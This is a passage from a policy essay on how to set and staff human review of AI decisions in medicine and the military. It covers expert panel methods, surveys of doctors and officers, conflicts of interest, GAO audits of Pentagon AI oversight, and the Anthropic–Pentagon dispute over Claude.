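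Medicine has long had workload limits. After newspapers exposed American laboratories that rushed through cervical smears, federal rules limited each technician to 100 slides in 24 hours. Laboratories must also re-examine at least a tenth of the smears that technicians call normal. Regulators set the cap more by judging what was tolerable than by measuring when accuracy collapses, and a reviewer of AI decisions might tire after far fewer or far more cases. A hospital could find its own limit by checking whether doctors catch fewer planted errors late in the day.

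Recording how long each review takes is the cheapest remedy and the easiest to misuse. In 2023 ProPublica reported from internal records that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each after an algorithm had flagged them. Cigna disputed the account of its process, but such a short average is strong evidence that nobody opened most of the files. Similar logs would have helped to settle the argument over Lavender. One second is too short for any real check, but three minutes doesn't prove that the reviewer read carefully, since they may have been doing something else. If managers set a minimum time, reviewers can leave the window open until it passes.

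None of these measures helps a reviewer who is afraid to refuse. Overriding the AI should take the thyroid specialist no more paperwork than agreeing with it, and a targeting officer should be able to hold a target without explaining to a superior why the day's total is down. Managers could check for this fear by comparing how often reviewers reject planted errors in routine work with how often they report them in an anonymous test. A much higher rate in the anonymous test would suggest that reviewers see the errors and let them through.

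### Whether the effort belongs elsewhere

Some critics would put less effort into human review if it is this unreliable. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that the phrase "human in the loop" often reassures the public without describing anything a person does. They cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 experiments, which found that people and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, and the combination did worst where the AI was better than the person. On this view, adding a reviewer to a very good system can make it less accurate, because people overrule it when it is right. Money spent on reviewers might save more lives if spent on better design, testing and monitoring.

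The finding is important but limited, because it compares performance with the *better* of the two. An organisation often can't identify which that is in advance, especially when an enemy changes tactics or a new kind of patient appears. Average accuracy also treats all errors alike. A doctor who wrongly delays five routine renewals but stops one that would have been fatal lowers average accuracy while improving the overall outcome. The review still gives strong reason to measure whether a human check improves a good system rather than assume that it must.

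Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, makes an argument about war that is related to O'Connor's. He thinks the biggest risk lies less in whether a person or a machine decides than in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", because without that check nobody can tell if a tool makes things better or worse. He adds that armed forces seldom get features for preventing civilian harm because they seldom ask for them. Both points are hard to dispute after Minab, though checking afterwards can't replace a check before a planned strike.

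Human review may fix responsibility on the wrong person. A common argument for keeping even weak review is that whoever signed can be questioned, disciplined or sued, and that a person who expects to answer for a decision may look harder at it. But the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish describes how an operator can become a "moral crumple zone" who, like the front of a car, absorbs the damage from a failure they had little power to prevent. Toro-Tobon makes the same complaint about doctors, who become the final guarantors of systems that developers built and hospitals bought. Ben Green, whom Wilson and colleagues quote, argues that oversight policies can even let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm.

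Nominal review is a poor basis for blame unless the reviewer could have acted differently. An officer who skips a photograph that was on the screen should be held responsible. But if the officer had fourteen minutes, a seven-year-old image and orders to hurry, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the pace and accepted the data. Recording that person's name beside the reviewer's, along with the workload and the age of the information, would make the signature better evidence of who was responsible.

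## How expert judgements are collected and turned into a threshold

Hospitals and armed forces usually have to decide how much review an AI system needs before they have good data on its errors. They can ask experts instead, but the answers depend a good deal on how they ask. In an ordinary meeting, a senior surgeon or a general may speak first, and the others may simply agree. To prevent this, formal methods of expert elicitation collect each person's judgement privately before the group discussion.

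### Running a panel

Suppose a health service wants to know whether an AI system may renew apixaban, an anti-clotting drug, with only an audit afterwards. Before experts rate this, the organisers have to define the task and its limits: adults already on the drug, an unchanged dose, a 30-day supply, and a doctor who reads one renewal in ten within a week. If they leave out the doctor's review, one expert may picture a doctor checking every renewal the next morning and another a small sample checked at the end of the year, so their ratings would not be comparable.

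*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) contains a form that could help with this step. The form came from the same Dagstuhl seminar as the four conditions for effective oversight. One part describes the task, the AI system, its users and their organisation. The rest covers who oversees the system, with what tools and authority, and how they monitor it, assess risks, decide and intervene. Whoever completes the form fills in the oversight parts separately for people who check single outputs in real time, people who track and redesign the system over longer periods, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties.

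The team tried the form on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics, and the same headings worked for all four. When they wrote down roles and decision thresholds for the hiring case, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other. They also found that filling in the form well required people who do the task, people who understand the technology and people who know AI governance and ethics. These lessons are useful, but they are the designers' own impressions from filling in their own form. None of the four cases was military, and the team did not test whether organisations that use the form make fewer errors. The form has a place for decision thresholds but no method for choosing them, so an organisation still needs a panel or a similar method.

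Next, the organisers choose the panel, which commonly has nine members. For apixaban, they might want GPs, cardiologists, a pharmacist, a kidney specialist and an emergency doctor who treats the bleeds. A mixed panel includes people who have seen different things go wrong, and makes it harder for one group's conflicts of interest to decide the result.

The organisers then write cases that are specific enough to rate. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, by Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, includes a sample form for medical panels on angina, chest pain from narrowed heart arteries. The form asks separately about widening the arteries with a balloon and about bypass surgery. It divides patients by how severe their symptoms are, which arteries are diseased, how well the heart pumps and how risky surgery would be. For apixaban, three levels of kidney function, two age groups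 and two intervals since the last blood test would give 12 cases.

Each member rates every case alone, from 1 (harms clearly outweigh benefits) to 9 (benefits clearly outweigh harms). The organisers then show members how the panel's ratings were spread, without names. The panel meets for a day or two to discuss the cases that divided it, and may rewrite any that were ambiguous. Everyone then rates again in private. The organisers take the median for each case, check how far the panel disagreed and record the minority's reasons.

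These are the steps of the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, which medicine uses to judge when a procedure is worth doing. Its panels are normally told to ignore cost. A panel on oversight would have to consider it, because saving doctors' time is one of the main reasons to choose audit over review.

The method descends from Delphi, which RAND, an American research organisation, developed in the late 1940s and early 1950s to explore whether experts agree. In a classic Delphi study, the members never meet. They fill in a questionnaire, receive an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and fill it in again, often for three or more rounds.

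In one of the first Delphi studies, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a set amount. The first estimates ran from 50 to 5,000, and by the last round the highest was a little more than twice the lowest. The study is good evidence that Delphi brings experts' estimates closer together, but it can't show whether the estimates became more accurate, because no such attack ever happened.

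Anonymity probably matters more in an army, where a captain may not want to contradict a colonel in person. But meetings let experts share knowledge. For example, a pharmacist can explain a drug interaction that the cardiologists had forgotten. An army could get some of both benefits by collecting anonymous ratings and reasons first, then holding separate discussions for junior and senior officers.

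### What to do with a split panel

To derive a threshold from ratings, the organisers can ask the panel to rate the same case at several error rates. In an invented example, nine experts rate whether the AI may renew apixaban with audit only, each time assuming a different number of serious errors.

| Serious errors per 10,000 renewals | Ratings | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | Inappropriate |
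| 10 | 2, 3, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | Uncertain |
| 1 | 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 8 | Appropriate |

A median of 7 or more normally means "appropriate", but if the panel disagrees, the answer is "uncertain" whatever the median. *A conceptual framework and protocol for defining clinical decision support objectives* gives the classic rule that a panel of eight to ten disagrees if at least three members choose 1 to 3 and at least three choose 7 to 9. The middle row has three ratings from 1 to 3 and five from 7 to 9, so its answer is "uncertain" even though its median is at least 7.

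The result depends on a single rating. If one of the experts who chose 3 had chosen 4, only two ratings would be in the bottom third and the same median would count as "appropriate". A health service shouldn't let a one-point difference in one expert's rating decide how it treats thousands of patients, so it should look at why the panel split before it applies any rule. Perhaps the three low raters were all thinking of patients with failing kidneys. The panel could then divide the case in two and might well agree on both parts. If the three instead think a serious bleed is worse than the others do, further discussion is unlikely to help.

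In ordinary medicine, when a treatment is rated "uncertain", the doctor and patient decide whether to use it. An oversight rule has to be definite, because the AI either waits for a doctor or doesn't. For apixaban, the stricter level seems the better default, because a bleed into the brain can't be reversed, while the service can relax review next year if the evidence improves. The three experts who had doubts may also have encountered a danger that the other six have not.

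One good objection to making this a general rule is that any three members of a nine-person panel can impose review by rating low enough. A member who honestly thinks a case deserves a 4 can help them do so by writing 3. Another objection is that stricter oversight isn't always safer. If nine naval officers split in the same way over missile defence, requiring approval for each shot could lose the ship. The organisers should therefore choose the default for each task before anyone rates it, by weighing the benefits of review against its drawbacks, and set a date to reconsider it.

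Disagreement among the experts should stay visible, whatever the default. Penn Medicine uses a scale for medical imaging that gives a case a 5 and the label "May Be Appropriate (with Disagreement)" when most panel members' ratings differ from the median. The label distinguishes a divided panel from one whose members all found the case borderline. This matters because a panel that agrees a case is borderline may only need more data. However, readers can't tell from the 5 which way most members leaned. Publishing all nine ratings would show this.

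The default also determines how much evidence a pilot must produce. If "uncertain" means audit, the threshold in the example is 10 serious errors per 10,000 renewals, and by the rule of three a pilot needs about 3,000 renewals without a serious error to show that the AI meets it. If "uncertain" means review, the threshold is 1 per 10,000 and the pilot needs about 30,000 renewals without a serious error. At the pace of requests in Utah's pilot, reaching 3,000 would take about a year and reaching 30,000 nearly ten years, even if every request counted.

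### Weighting experts by their accuracy

A median gives every expert the same influence, including those who are usually wrong. Roger Cooke's method bases each expert's influence on a test. Experts answer "seed" questions to which only the organisers know the answers. For each question, they give a best estimate, which they think is as likely to be too low as too high, and a range that they are 90% sure contains the true answer.

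Two scores come out of this. Calibration measures whether the true answers fall where the expert's ranges imply they should: 5% below the range, 45% between its bottom and the best estimate, 45% between the best estimate and its top, and 5% above. If s is the share of answers that actually fell in each of the four places and p is the expected share, the gap between them over N questions is

2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

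An expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as they did. Statisticians approximate this probability with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.

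Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. The first expert's ranges contain nine of the true answers, five below the best estimate and four above it, and the tenth answer is above the range. The gap is 1.5 and the calibration score is 0.68. The second expert's ranges are narrower, so the information score is twice as high, but they contain only four of the answers, with three below the range and three above. The gap is 15 and the calibration score is 0.002. Even without a cut-off, the first expert would get more than 99% of the combined weight, because the second expert's higher information score does little to offset such poor calibration.

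Colson and Cooke tested the approach on 33 studies in 2017 by weighting experts on their answers to some of the seed questions and checking those weights on the rest. The weighted panels mostly did better than panels that counted everyone equally. But good performance on seed questions helps only if those questions resemble the one the panel has to answer. A cardiologist who knows national stroke figures may have no idea how often an AI system misreads a kidney test.

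Clinical organisers can find suitable questions fairly easily. They might ask experts how many of 1,000 patients on apixaban at a particular hospital had a serious bleed last year, or how many refill requests its pharmacists queried, and then look up the answers. Military organisers have fewer questions to choose from, because the true outcomes of many strikes are unknown or secret, and old answers go out of date quickly when an enemy adapts. They have records from exercises, test ranges and repair shops, so Cooke's method should work much better for judgements about gearbox faults than for those about camouflaged launchers.

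The method also doesn't work for the question in the table, because whether an AI should be allowed to act alone has no true value to score answers against. It does work for related quantities, such as the AI's error rate or the share of errors that a tired reviewer catches. It would be sensible to estimate those with weighted experts, then give the estimates to a RAND/UCLA panel whose members judge what risk is acceptable. The panel's votes should be equal, because skill at predicting bleeds doesn't entitle a cardiologist to a bigger say in how many are tolerable.

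### What doctors and officers say when asked

Surveys reach far more people than panels do, but their questions are mostly about AI in general. In a survey by Sermo, an online network for doctors, 99% of respondents agreed that physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. None thought AI should manage routine clinical decisions without a physician's oversight, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*.

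The same doctors split on whether a physician must always review AI-generated recommendations before patients see them. Only 42% said yes, while 49% would let patients see them unreviewed within limits and 9% would allow it in most situations. So more than half accept some advice reaching patients that no doctor has read, though nearly all want doctors to have final authority. These views are compatible if "final authority" means being able to overrule the AI later. The 99% figure therefore doesn't establish support for review before action, which is a reason not to base an oversight level on it.

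The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026 (The ASCO Post, *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption*). It found that 81% used AI in their work, up from 38% in 2023 (AMA, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*). Nearly half strongly opposed patients using AI to interpret radiology or pathology results without a physician (AuntMinnie, *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results*). These doctors have an interest in not being replaced, but they are also evidently not persuaded that AI can replace them, even though most physicians now use it as an assistant.

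Doctors also want to help set the rules. In the same survey, 85% expected to be consulted or directly involved when their organisation decides whether to adopt AI (HealthLeaders' *Physician AI Adoption Surges*).

Military surveys are rarer. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an experiment from October 2023 with senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read descriptions of a war in which the US Army used a new AI technology, and rated their trust in the technology. The descriptions varied nine features at random, including the AI's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians killed, and who regulated the technology. This design shows how much each feature affects trust when officers have to consider all nine together.

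On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.68 when people and the AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. They also trusted manually operated systems less than shared control. Trust fell further when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes. But moving from the lowest to the highest number of civilian deaths cut trust by 0.31, about three times the effect of full autonomy.

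The experiment measured trust, not permission, and 0.59 is still on the trusting side of the scale. One officer did name a threshold, wanting "precision above 95 percent accuracy" for strike systems with no human to hold accountable. Over 13,000 targets, as in the Iran war, 95% accuracy would mean 650 wrong strikes, which the officer might not have accepted. Panels should therefore give experts counts as well as percentages.

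Finnish officers were more enthusiastic about AI. For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 students (69% of those invited) on the Finnish General Staff Officer Course between 2023 and 2025. The officers strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks as long as people stayed involved. In autumn 2025, opinion moved clearly against limiting AI to routine data collection and monitoring. Most respondents then favoured using it as widely as possible, because they thought limits would only give an adversary the advantage.

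The survey doesn't establish which level of oversight the officers had in mind. Turunen and Keinonen summarise the condition as "human on the loop", or supervision, but many officers wrote that people should always have the last word, which sounds more like approval. The officers were also told to assume that the law allowed each use and that other NATO members had approved something similar, which removes two of the main reasons an officer might object.

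These surveys could help organisers choose panel members, for example to include both officers who would use AI as widely as possible and officers who distrust it. None of the surveys could set a threshold for a particular task.

### When trusted experts disagree

Panels treat disagreement as a problem to reduce or record. *In the Moment*, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, instead tries to build it into the AI. According to DARPA's page on the programme, the aim is to find out whether people are more willing to delegate high-stakes decisions to an AI system aligned with them as individuals. Its first subject was battlefield triage, in which a medic with too many casualties decides whom to treat first. Triage requires both military and medical judgement, and experienced medics often choose differently, with no agreed way to say who was right.

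The researchers first measured what the medics disagree about. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents triage scenarios from this work and takes its attributes from earlier literature and interviews with triage experts. The attributes include fairness, aversion to risk and "moral desert", the belief that a patient's conduct should affect their priority. *ALIGN* (2025) gives an example in which a thief and a person who tried to stop the theft are both injured, the thief more severely. An unadjusted language model treated the thief first. When the researchers set the model to give moral desert a high weight, it chose the other patient.

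*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team measured these attributes in people. Participants answered short "probes", each a hard choice designed to bring out one attribute. One set tested how strongly a medic prefers saving the most lives to helping the most badly injured. Another tested how much weight the medic gives to a patient's later quality of life. Because people don't choose the same way every time, the team turned each person's answers into a probability distribution. They then compared it with the distribution of an AI system's choices. Participants also saw the decisions of unnamed decision-makers, without being told that these were AI systems, and rated how much they trusted them.

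In early results from 32 participants, including military medics, emergency physicians and nurses, closer alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. The team had used about 12 probes per attribute, although its analysis suggested that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50. After the team revised the scenarios and added injury scores, alignment predicted trust and delegation for saving lives but not for quality of life. Effects for both attributes appeared only when the team recalculated the results with a new scoring method. The new method may well be better, but the team developed it because the old one had performed poorly on these data, so the quality-of-life effect needs to be tested on new data.

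Later results are stronger. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report on 64 military medical staff, drawn from a group that consisted mostly of combat medics. They measured how far each person

- favours patients who were not to blame for the incident;
- favours members of their own unit;
- protects their own safety;
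- searches for more casualties instead of staying with the current ones.

Alignment predicted trust only modestly, with a correlation of about 0.22, and accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. When participants had to delegate to either an aligned system or an unadjusted one, they chose the aligned system 85% of the time. This matched the programme's target for its second phase, up from 60%, according to the contractor Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*.

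The 85% figure is impressive as a preference between two systems, but it can't show that medics would hand over a real casualty to either. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, takes trust to mean willingness to delegate difficult decisions, and a forced choice measures only part of that. The figure also can't show that patients would do better, because people may like decisions that resemble their own, including their mistakes. British scientists ran similar trials with military medics at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* announced the trials the following March but gave no results.

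The programme's most useful finding for setting oversight levels may be that its researchers were able to measure differences between experts. If a panel splits because some members consistently give more weight to saving the most lives, another Delphi round may only tire them into compromising. Measuring members' priorities separately could help the organisers tell a difference in priorities from a dispute about facts.

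Giving each medic an AI that matches their own views avoids having to combine those views, but casualties would then get different treatment depending on whose system was in use. Kitware says the second phase is meant to enable "human-off-the-loop delegation", so there might be nobody present to notice the difference. Some of the measured preferences should not be options, because the First Geneva Convention allows medics to put one wounded soldier ahead of another only for urgent medical reasons. That rules out favouring their own unit or punishing the enemy. An army would have to exclude such preferences before it matched an AI to anyone, no matter how many of its medics would trust the result.

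## What goes wrong when sector experts set the threshold

Even a well-run panel of experts can set a bad threshold if its members misunderstand the system or stand to gain from the result. An army therefore has good reason to stop its medics' AI from favouring their own unit, even though this overrules some of its own experts. A good threshold can also fail later if there aren't enough staff to apply it or someone more powerful overrides it.

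### Knowing the task but not the model

The case for sector experts is that they can recognise a dangerous answer that looks fine to everyone else. In its 2025 advice on the US government's AI plan, the American Medical Association called clinicians "uniquely qualified" to judge whether a tool is valid for a given condition and fits the standard of care.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana and colleagues, 2015) describes models trained on the records of pneumonia patients, which learned that having asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying. Patients with asthma had died less often because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to treat at home would have sent home some of the patients in most danger. The engineers could see the pattern, but it took medical knowledge to explain why acting on it would be deadly.

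Doctors can also miss failures that an engineer or statistician would find. Hundreds of American hospitals used an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, built by the medical records company Epic. Wong and colleagues (2021) checked it against about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The alarm missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, while going off in 18% of all stays. Doctors who worked with it every day noticed the false alarms. But a doctor who spots sepsis unaided has little reason to check whether the alarm went off, so someone had to count the cases it missed.

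On the panel that rated apixaban renewals, a cardiologist knows how often a bleed kills. An engineer would ask what the AI does when the latest kidney test is missing. A human-factors specialist, who studies how people work with machines, would ask whether the doctor doing the audit sees that test on the same screen or has to open another program to find it.

Nobody seems to have compared clinician-only panels with mixed ones on AI oversight, so the argument for mixed panels rests on cases like these. A health service could test it by describing the same system to several panels of each kind, without telling them about a known fault, and checking which panels asked for the right safeguard. Until then, it seems sensible for engineers and human-factors specialists to estimate error rates and how many errors reviewers catch, though they have no special claim to vote on how many bleeds are tolerable.

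Engineers on a panel also need access to the system. In a recent government audit of military AI, an Air Force respondent complained that suppliers were not transparent about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Testing from outside can only partly replace that access, because nobody can try every possible input.

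The Hearing Review reports that the AMA wants third parties, not developers, to judge whether a clinical tool's explanations are good enough. This is a good idea that armies could copy. A panel could go further and treat a supplier's refusal to disclose known failures as a reason to keep the stricter oversight level.

### What the experts stand to gain

The people who set an oversight threshold often also do the overseeing. A radiologist who insists on two readers per scan protects radiologists' jobs, while an overworked family doctor who votes for audit might get to work fewer hours. These interests push the threshold in opposite directions, so assuming that all doctors are too strict won't correct for them.

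There is some evidence that a panel's membership affects its ratings. Kahan and colleagues (1996) compared ratings from panels that used the RAND/UCLA method and found that doctors who perform a procedure rated it more favourably than generalists did. The specialists may know its benefits better, so the gap doesn't prove bias. But a health service could still get a different threshold by inviting different doctors.

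The rule for when review is worthwhile helps to identify where an interest could distort the estimates.

| Party | What it may want | Estimate it may distort |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who review | To keep paid work, or to shed unpaid work | The share of AI errors that they catch, too high or too low |
| Commanders | Speed | The loss from delay, too high |
| Developers | Sales | The AI's error rate, too low |
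| Anyone who will not pay for the damage | Lower costs | The loss from an error, too low |

The problem in the last row is why arguments about oversight so often turn into arguments about liability. In the earlier renewal example where nothing was reversible, review cost 17 and prevented a loss of 60. A clinic that paid for all of the review but bore only a fifth of the damage would spend 17 to save 12, so it would choose an audit even though review would be better overall.

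Medical associations have pressed for others to carry more of that liability. On 29 October 2026 the AMA published a framework on who should be responsible for decisions, actions and failures involving clinical AI (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The AMA presents it as a call for clear accountability that would protect patients. It has long argued for limiting doctors' liability for using AI (Medical Economics). In 2024 its then president, Jesse Ehrenfeld, objected to a federal anti-discrimination rule because, he said, the clinician alone would be liable if an algorithm discriminated against a patient (Law360).

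Ehrenfeld told TechNation that the party that ought to answer for an algorithm's faults is often its developer, its vendor, or whoever installed or bought it, and in American health care that is frequently not the doctor. Hospitals and medical groups made a similar case to the FDA in October 2026. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that they want technology companies held responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. In comments, providers agreed that devices should be monitored after sale but thought manufacturers should do it (MedTech Dive).

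These arguments are strong for faults that a doctor can't see. No doctor in Michigan could have worked out from one patient that the sepsis alarm was missing two cases in three. The arguments are weaker for errors visible on the screen, such as an order for 90 days when the doctor meant 30. They are also somewhat at odds with the Sermo survey, in which nearly all the doctors wanted to keep final authority. A doctor who has final authority but no liability has less reason to read carefully, although a developer that has to pay for errors has more reason to prevent them. It would be fair for liability to follow control, so that the developer answers for the error rate it advertised, the hospital for the reviewer's workload, and the doctor for what a careful reader would have caught.

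The AMA's other positions also mix principle with self-interest. In its 2026 proposals to the FDA, it calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation (AMA), which few people would oppose. The AMA's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* is more contentious because it insists on a clear line between AI as a tool and the practice of medicine. That line reserves the practice of medicine for the AMA's members, but it also has a public justification, since software, unlike a doctor, can't lose a licence and a livelihood for harming patients.

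A viewpoint in *JAMA Internal Medicine* takes nearly the opposite position. According to *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025), it proposes a licensing framework for AI, arguing that clinicians already use general-purpose language models that remain largely unregulated. With its proposed competency tests, the FDA borrows from licensing without calling the software a practitioner.

Companies have interests too, and they were well represented among the comments on the FDA's paper. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, puts the total at more than 500 in *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that rules "poorly calibrated, in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools, discourage investment or hand leadership to other countries. The Chamber's members include device makers and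 AI developers, but also health systems and employers that pay for care, and it asks the FDA to make clinician oversight central to the framework's design. Its point about delay is fair, because the rule for review also counts delay as a drawback.

In an earlier round of comments, the device lobby AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing powers were enough for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its procedures (RAPS). Each position suits that group's members, which is a reason to check the arguments but not to ignore them.

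Guideline writers have a standard remedy for conflicts of interest. In *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), the US Institute of Medicine recommended that people with conflicts should be a minority of any panel and should never chair it. This works for shares and consulting fees, but it can't remove a profession's interest in its own work, which every radiologist on a panel about radiology shares. Organisers can at least mix professions and publish each rating beside the rater's job and sources of income. They can also replace opinion with measurement where possible. For example, a hospital can plant known errors among the cases and count how many its doctors catch.

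### People who are not in the room

Grace Cordovano, a patient advocate, told the FDA's digital health advisory committee that patients were "at a complete disadvantage" because they have no idea where AI is used in their care. She cited a survey in which about 91% of patients wanted to know if AI contributed to decisions or messages about their care, and asked for a structured way for patients to give feedback (MedTech Dive). The AMA also wants patients involved in federal policy on AI.

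One seat on a panel would not give a patient much power. In the earlier apixaban example, with one serious error per 10,000 renewals, the nine ratings had a median of 8. If a patient had replaced any one of the raters and given the lowest possible score, the median would have fallen no lower than 7, and the panel would still have found the AI "appropriate".

Patients' views may also differ from what doctors expect. Devereaux and colleagues (2001) asked 61 patients at risk of an irregular heartbeat, and 63 doctors, about warfarin, an older anti-clotting drug. On average, the patients would accept about 17 additional bleeds per 100 people treated in return for protection against stroke, while the doctors would accept about 10. Such patients might worry more than a panel of doctors about a late renewal, and so might want less review. The study was small and did not involve AI, but it suggests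 a better use of patients' time than a single vote. A health service could survey a few hundred patients on how they weigh a bleed against a stroke, and give the panel those weights.

Civilians in a war zone rarely have even one seat. An army can't invite people from a town it may attack next month to discuss its targeting software, and it wouldn't show them the data if it could. Somebody else would have to speak for them, and each candidate has a weakness:

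- Specialists in civilian harm inside the military can see classified data, but they depend on the commanders they criticise, who can cut their posts, as US Central Command did.
- The Red Cross and monitoring groups such as Airwars are independent. They mostly lack access to the data, and the Red Cross could hardly help one side set its targeting rules and remain neutral.
- Elected leaders can weigh the lives of strangers against those of soldiers, but only the soldiers' families vote for them.
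- The civilians' own government can protest, if the army needs its cooperation. In Afghanistan, President Hamid Karzai complained repeatedly about air strikes, and in 2009 the American commander, Stanley McChrystal, restricted strikes on homes. An enemy government has no such influence.

Medical research has a precedent for representing people who can't easily speak for themselves. When an American ethics board reviews a study on prisoners, federal rules require at least one member to be a prisoner or a suitable representative of prisoners. Most of the other members must have no connection to the prison. An army could likewise put a civilian-harm specialist on any panel that sets a threshold for strikes. The specialist would have full access to the data and would not report to the officers who want the strikes. The specialist might still lose most arguments, but a recorded objection would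 be hard to ignore after an incident like the Minab strike.

### Too few people to do the checking

On 14 October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office published *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit of the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" programme, which aims to make the department's AI safe, trustworthy and lawful. According to the audit, the Chief Digital and AI Office writes the guidance, and the armed services and agencies carry it out. The programme is one of the few AI-specific checks on targeting software that falls outside Directive 3000.09.

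Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the central office had filled only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts, which included one for an AI ethicist, by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan were incomplete in April. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. The office had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary of defence, but the reorganisation put it under the department's research chief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

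A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because officials had other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that they had run into problems in those months that the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own governance system and struggled to find out how others did it. Bot Mutiny reports that the council has resumed meeting but still has no charter, so GAO considers it "at risk of lapsing again".

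The department reported 378 uses of AI in February. If the central office checked each one, three people would have 126 each, and a full team of ten would have about 38 each. In practice the services do most of the checking, and there is a good argument for that, because the Navy knows more about ships than a central office does. But GAO's survey of ten parts of the department, each reporting on one use of AI, suggests that local checking is uneven. Nine had set up oversight bodies or taken steps to, but four said that no requirements for their chosen system matched the department's principles, and three weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor its output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Marine Corps reported that the programme's tools were not available on classified systems, where much of the most dangerous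 work happens.

The audit's ten uses, out of 378, are too few to generalise from, as GAO acknowledges. The audit also counted posts, meetings and documents instead of errors, so it can't show that understaffing led to any bad decisions. The shortage isn't new. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon couldn't fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce, which makes it hard to plan for enough staff.

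GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing, and the Pentagon agreed to both. The agreement means little, though, because the same officials don't expect to hire anyone. A stronger remedy would tie the oversight level to the staff available. If the auditors' posts stay empty, a system approved for audit should return to review before action, because an audit that nobody has time to carry out can't reverse any harm. Commanders who want speed would then have a reason to fill the posts. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Oliverio that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", since good testing also teaches operators what a system can and can't do.

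### When someone overrules the experts

Experts may set a sound threshold but have no power to enforce it. In Utah, state officials approved the AI prescribing pilot without the medical licensing board. In defence, a dispute over Anthropic's model Claude has involved the supplier, the government and the courts.

Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can shut a supplier out of defence work.

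Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's reasons in a statement in February 2026. On weapons, he argued that today's best models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no person involved, although such weapons may one day be important for defence. On surveillance, he was concerned that AI can combine scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law has not caught up.

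The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. In court, the government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed less about how to use Claude than about who decides its uses and who may change that decision later. Anthropic's best argument is that a model's maker has seen more of its failures than any commander has. That supports a warning about reliability, but it gives the company no special authority on surveillance, which is a question of rights. The Pentagon can fairly reply that an elected government answers to voters for its wars and a supplier doesn't, and that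 no unit can depend on software that its maker might restrict halfway through an operation. But "lawful" is a loose limit on weapons, since Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous ones after senior review.

Each side has won one ruling so far. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation two to one, with the majority accepting the government's security argument. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. Both rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier, and neither decides how much human approval a weapon needs.

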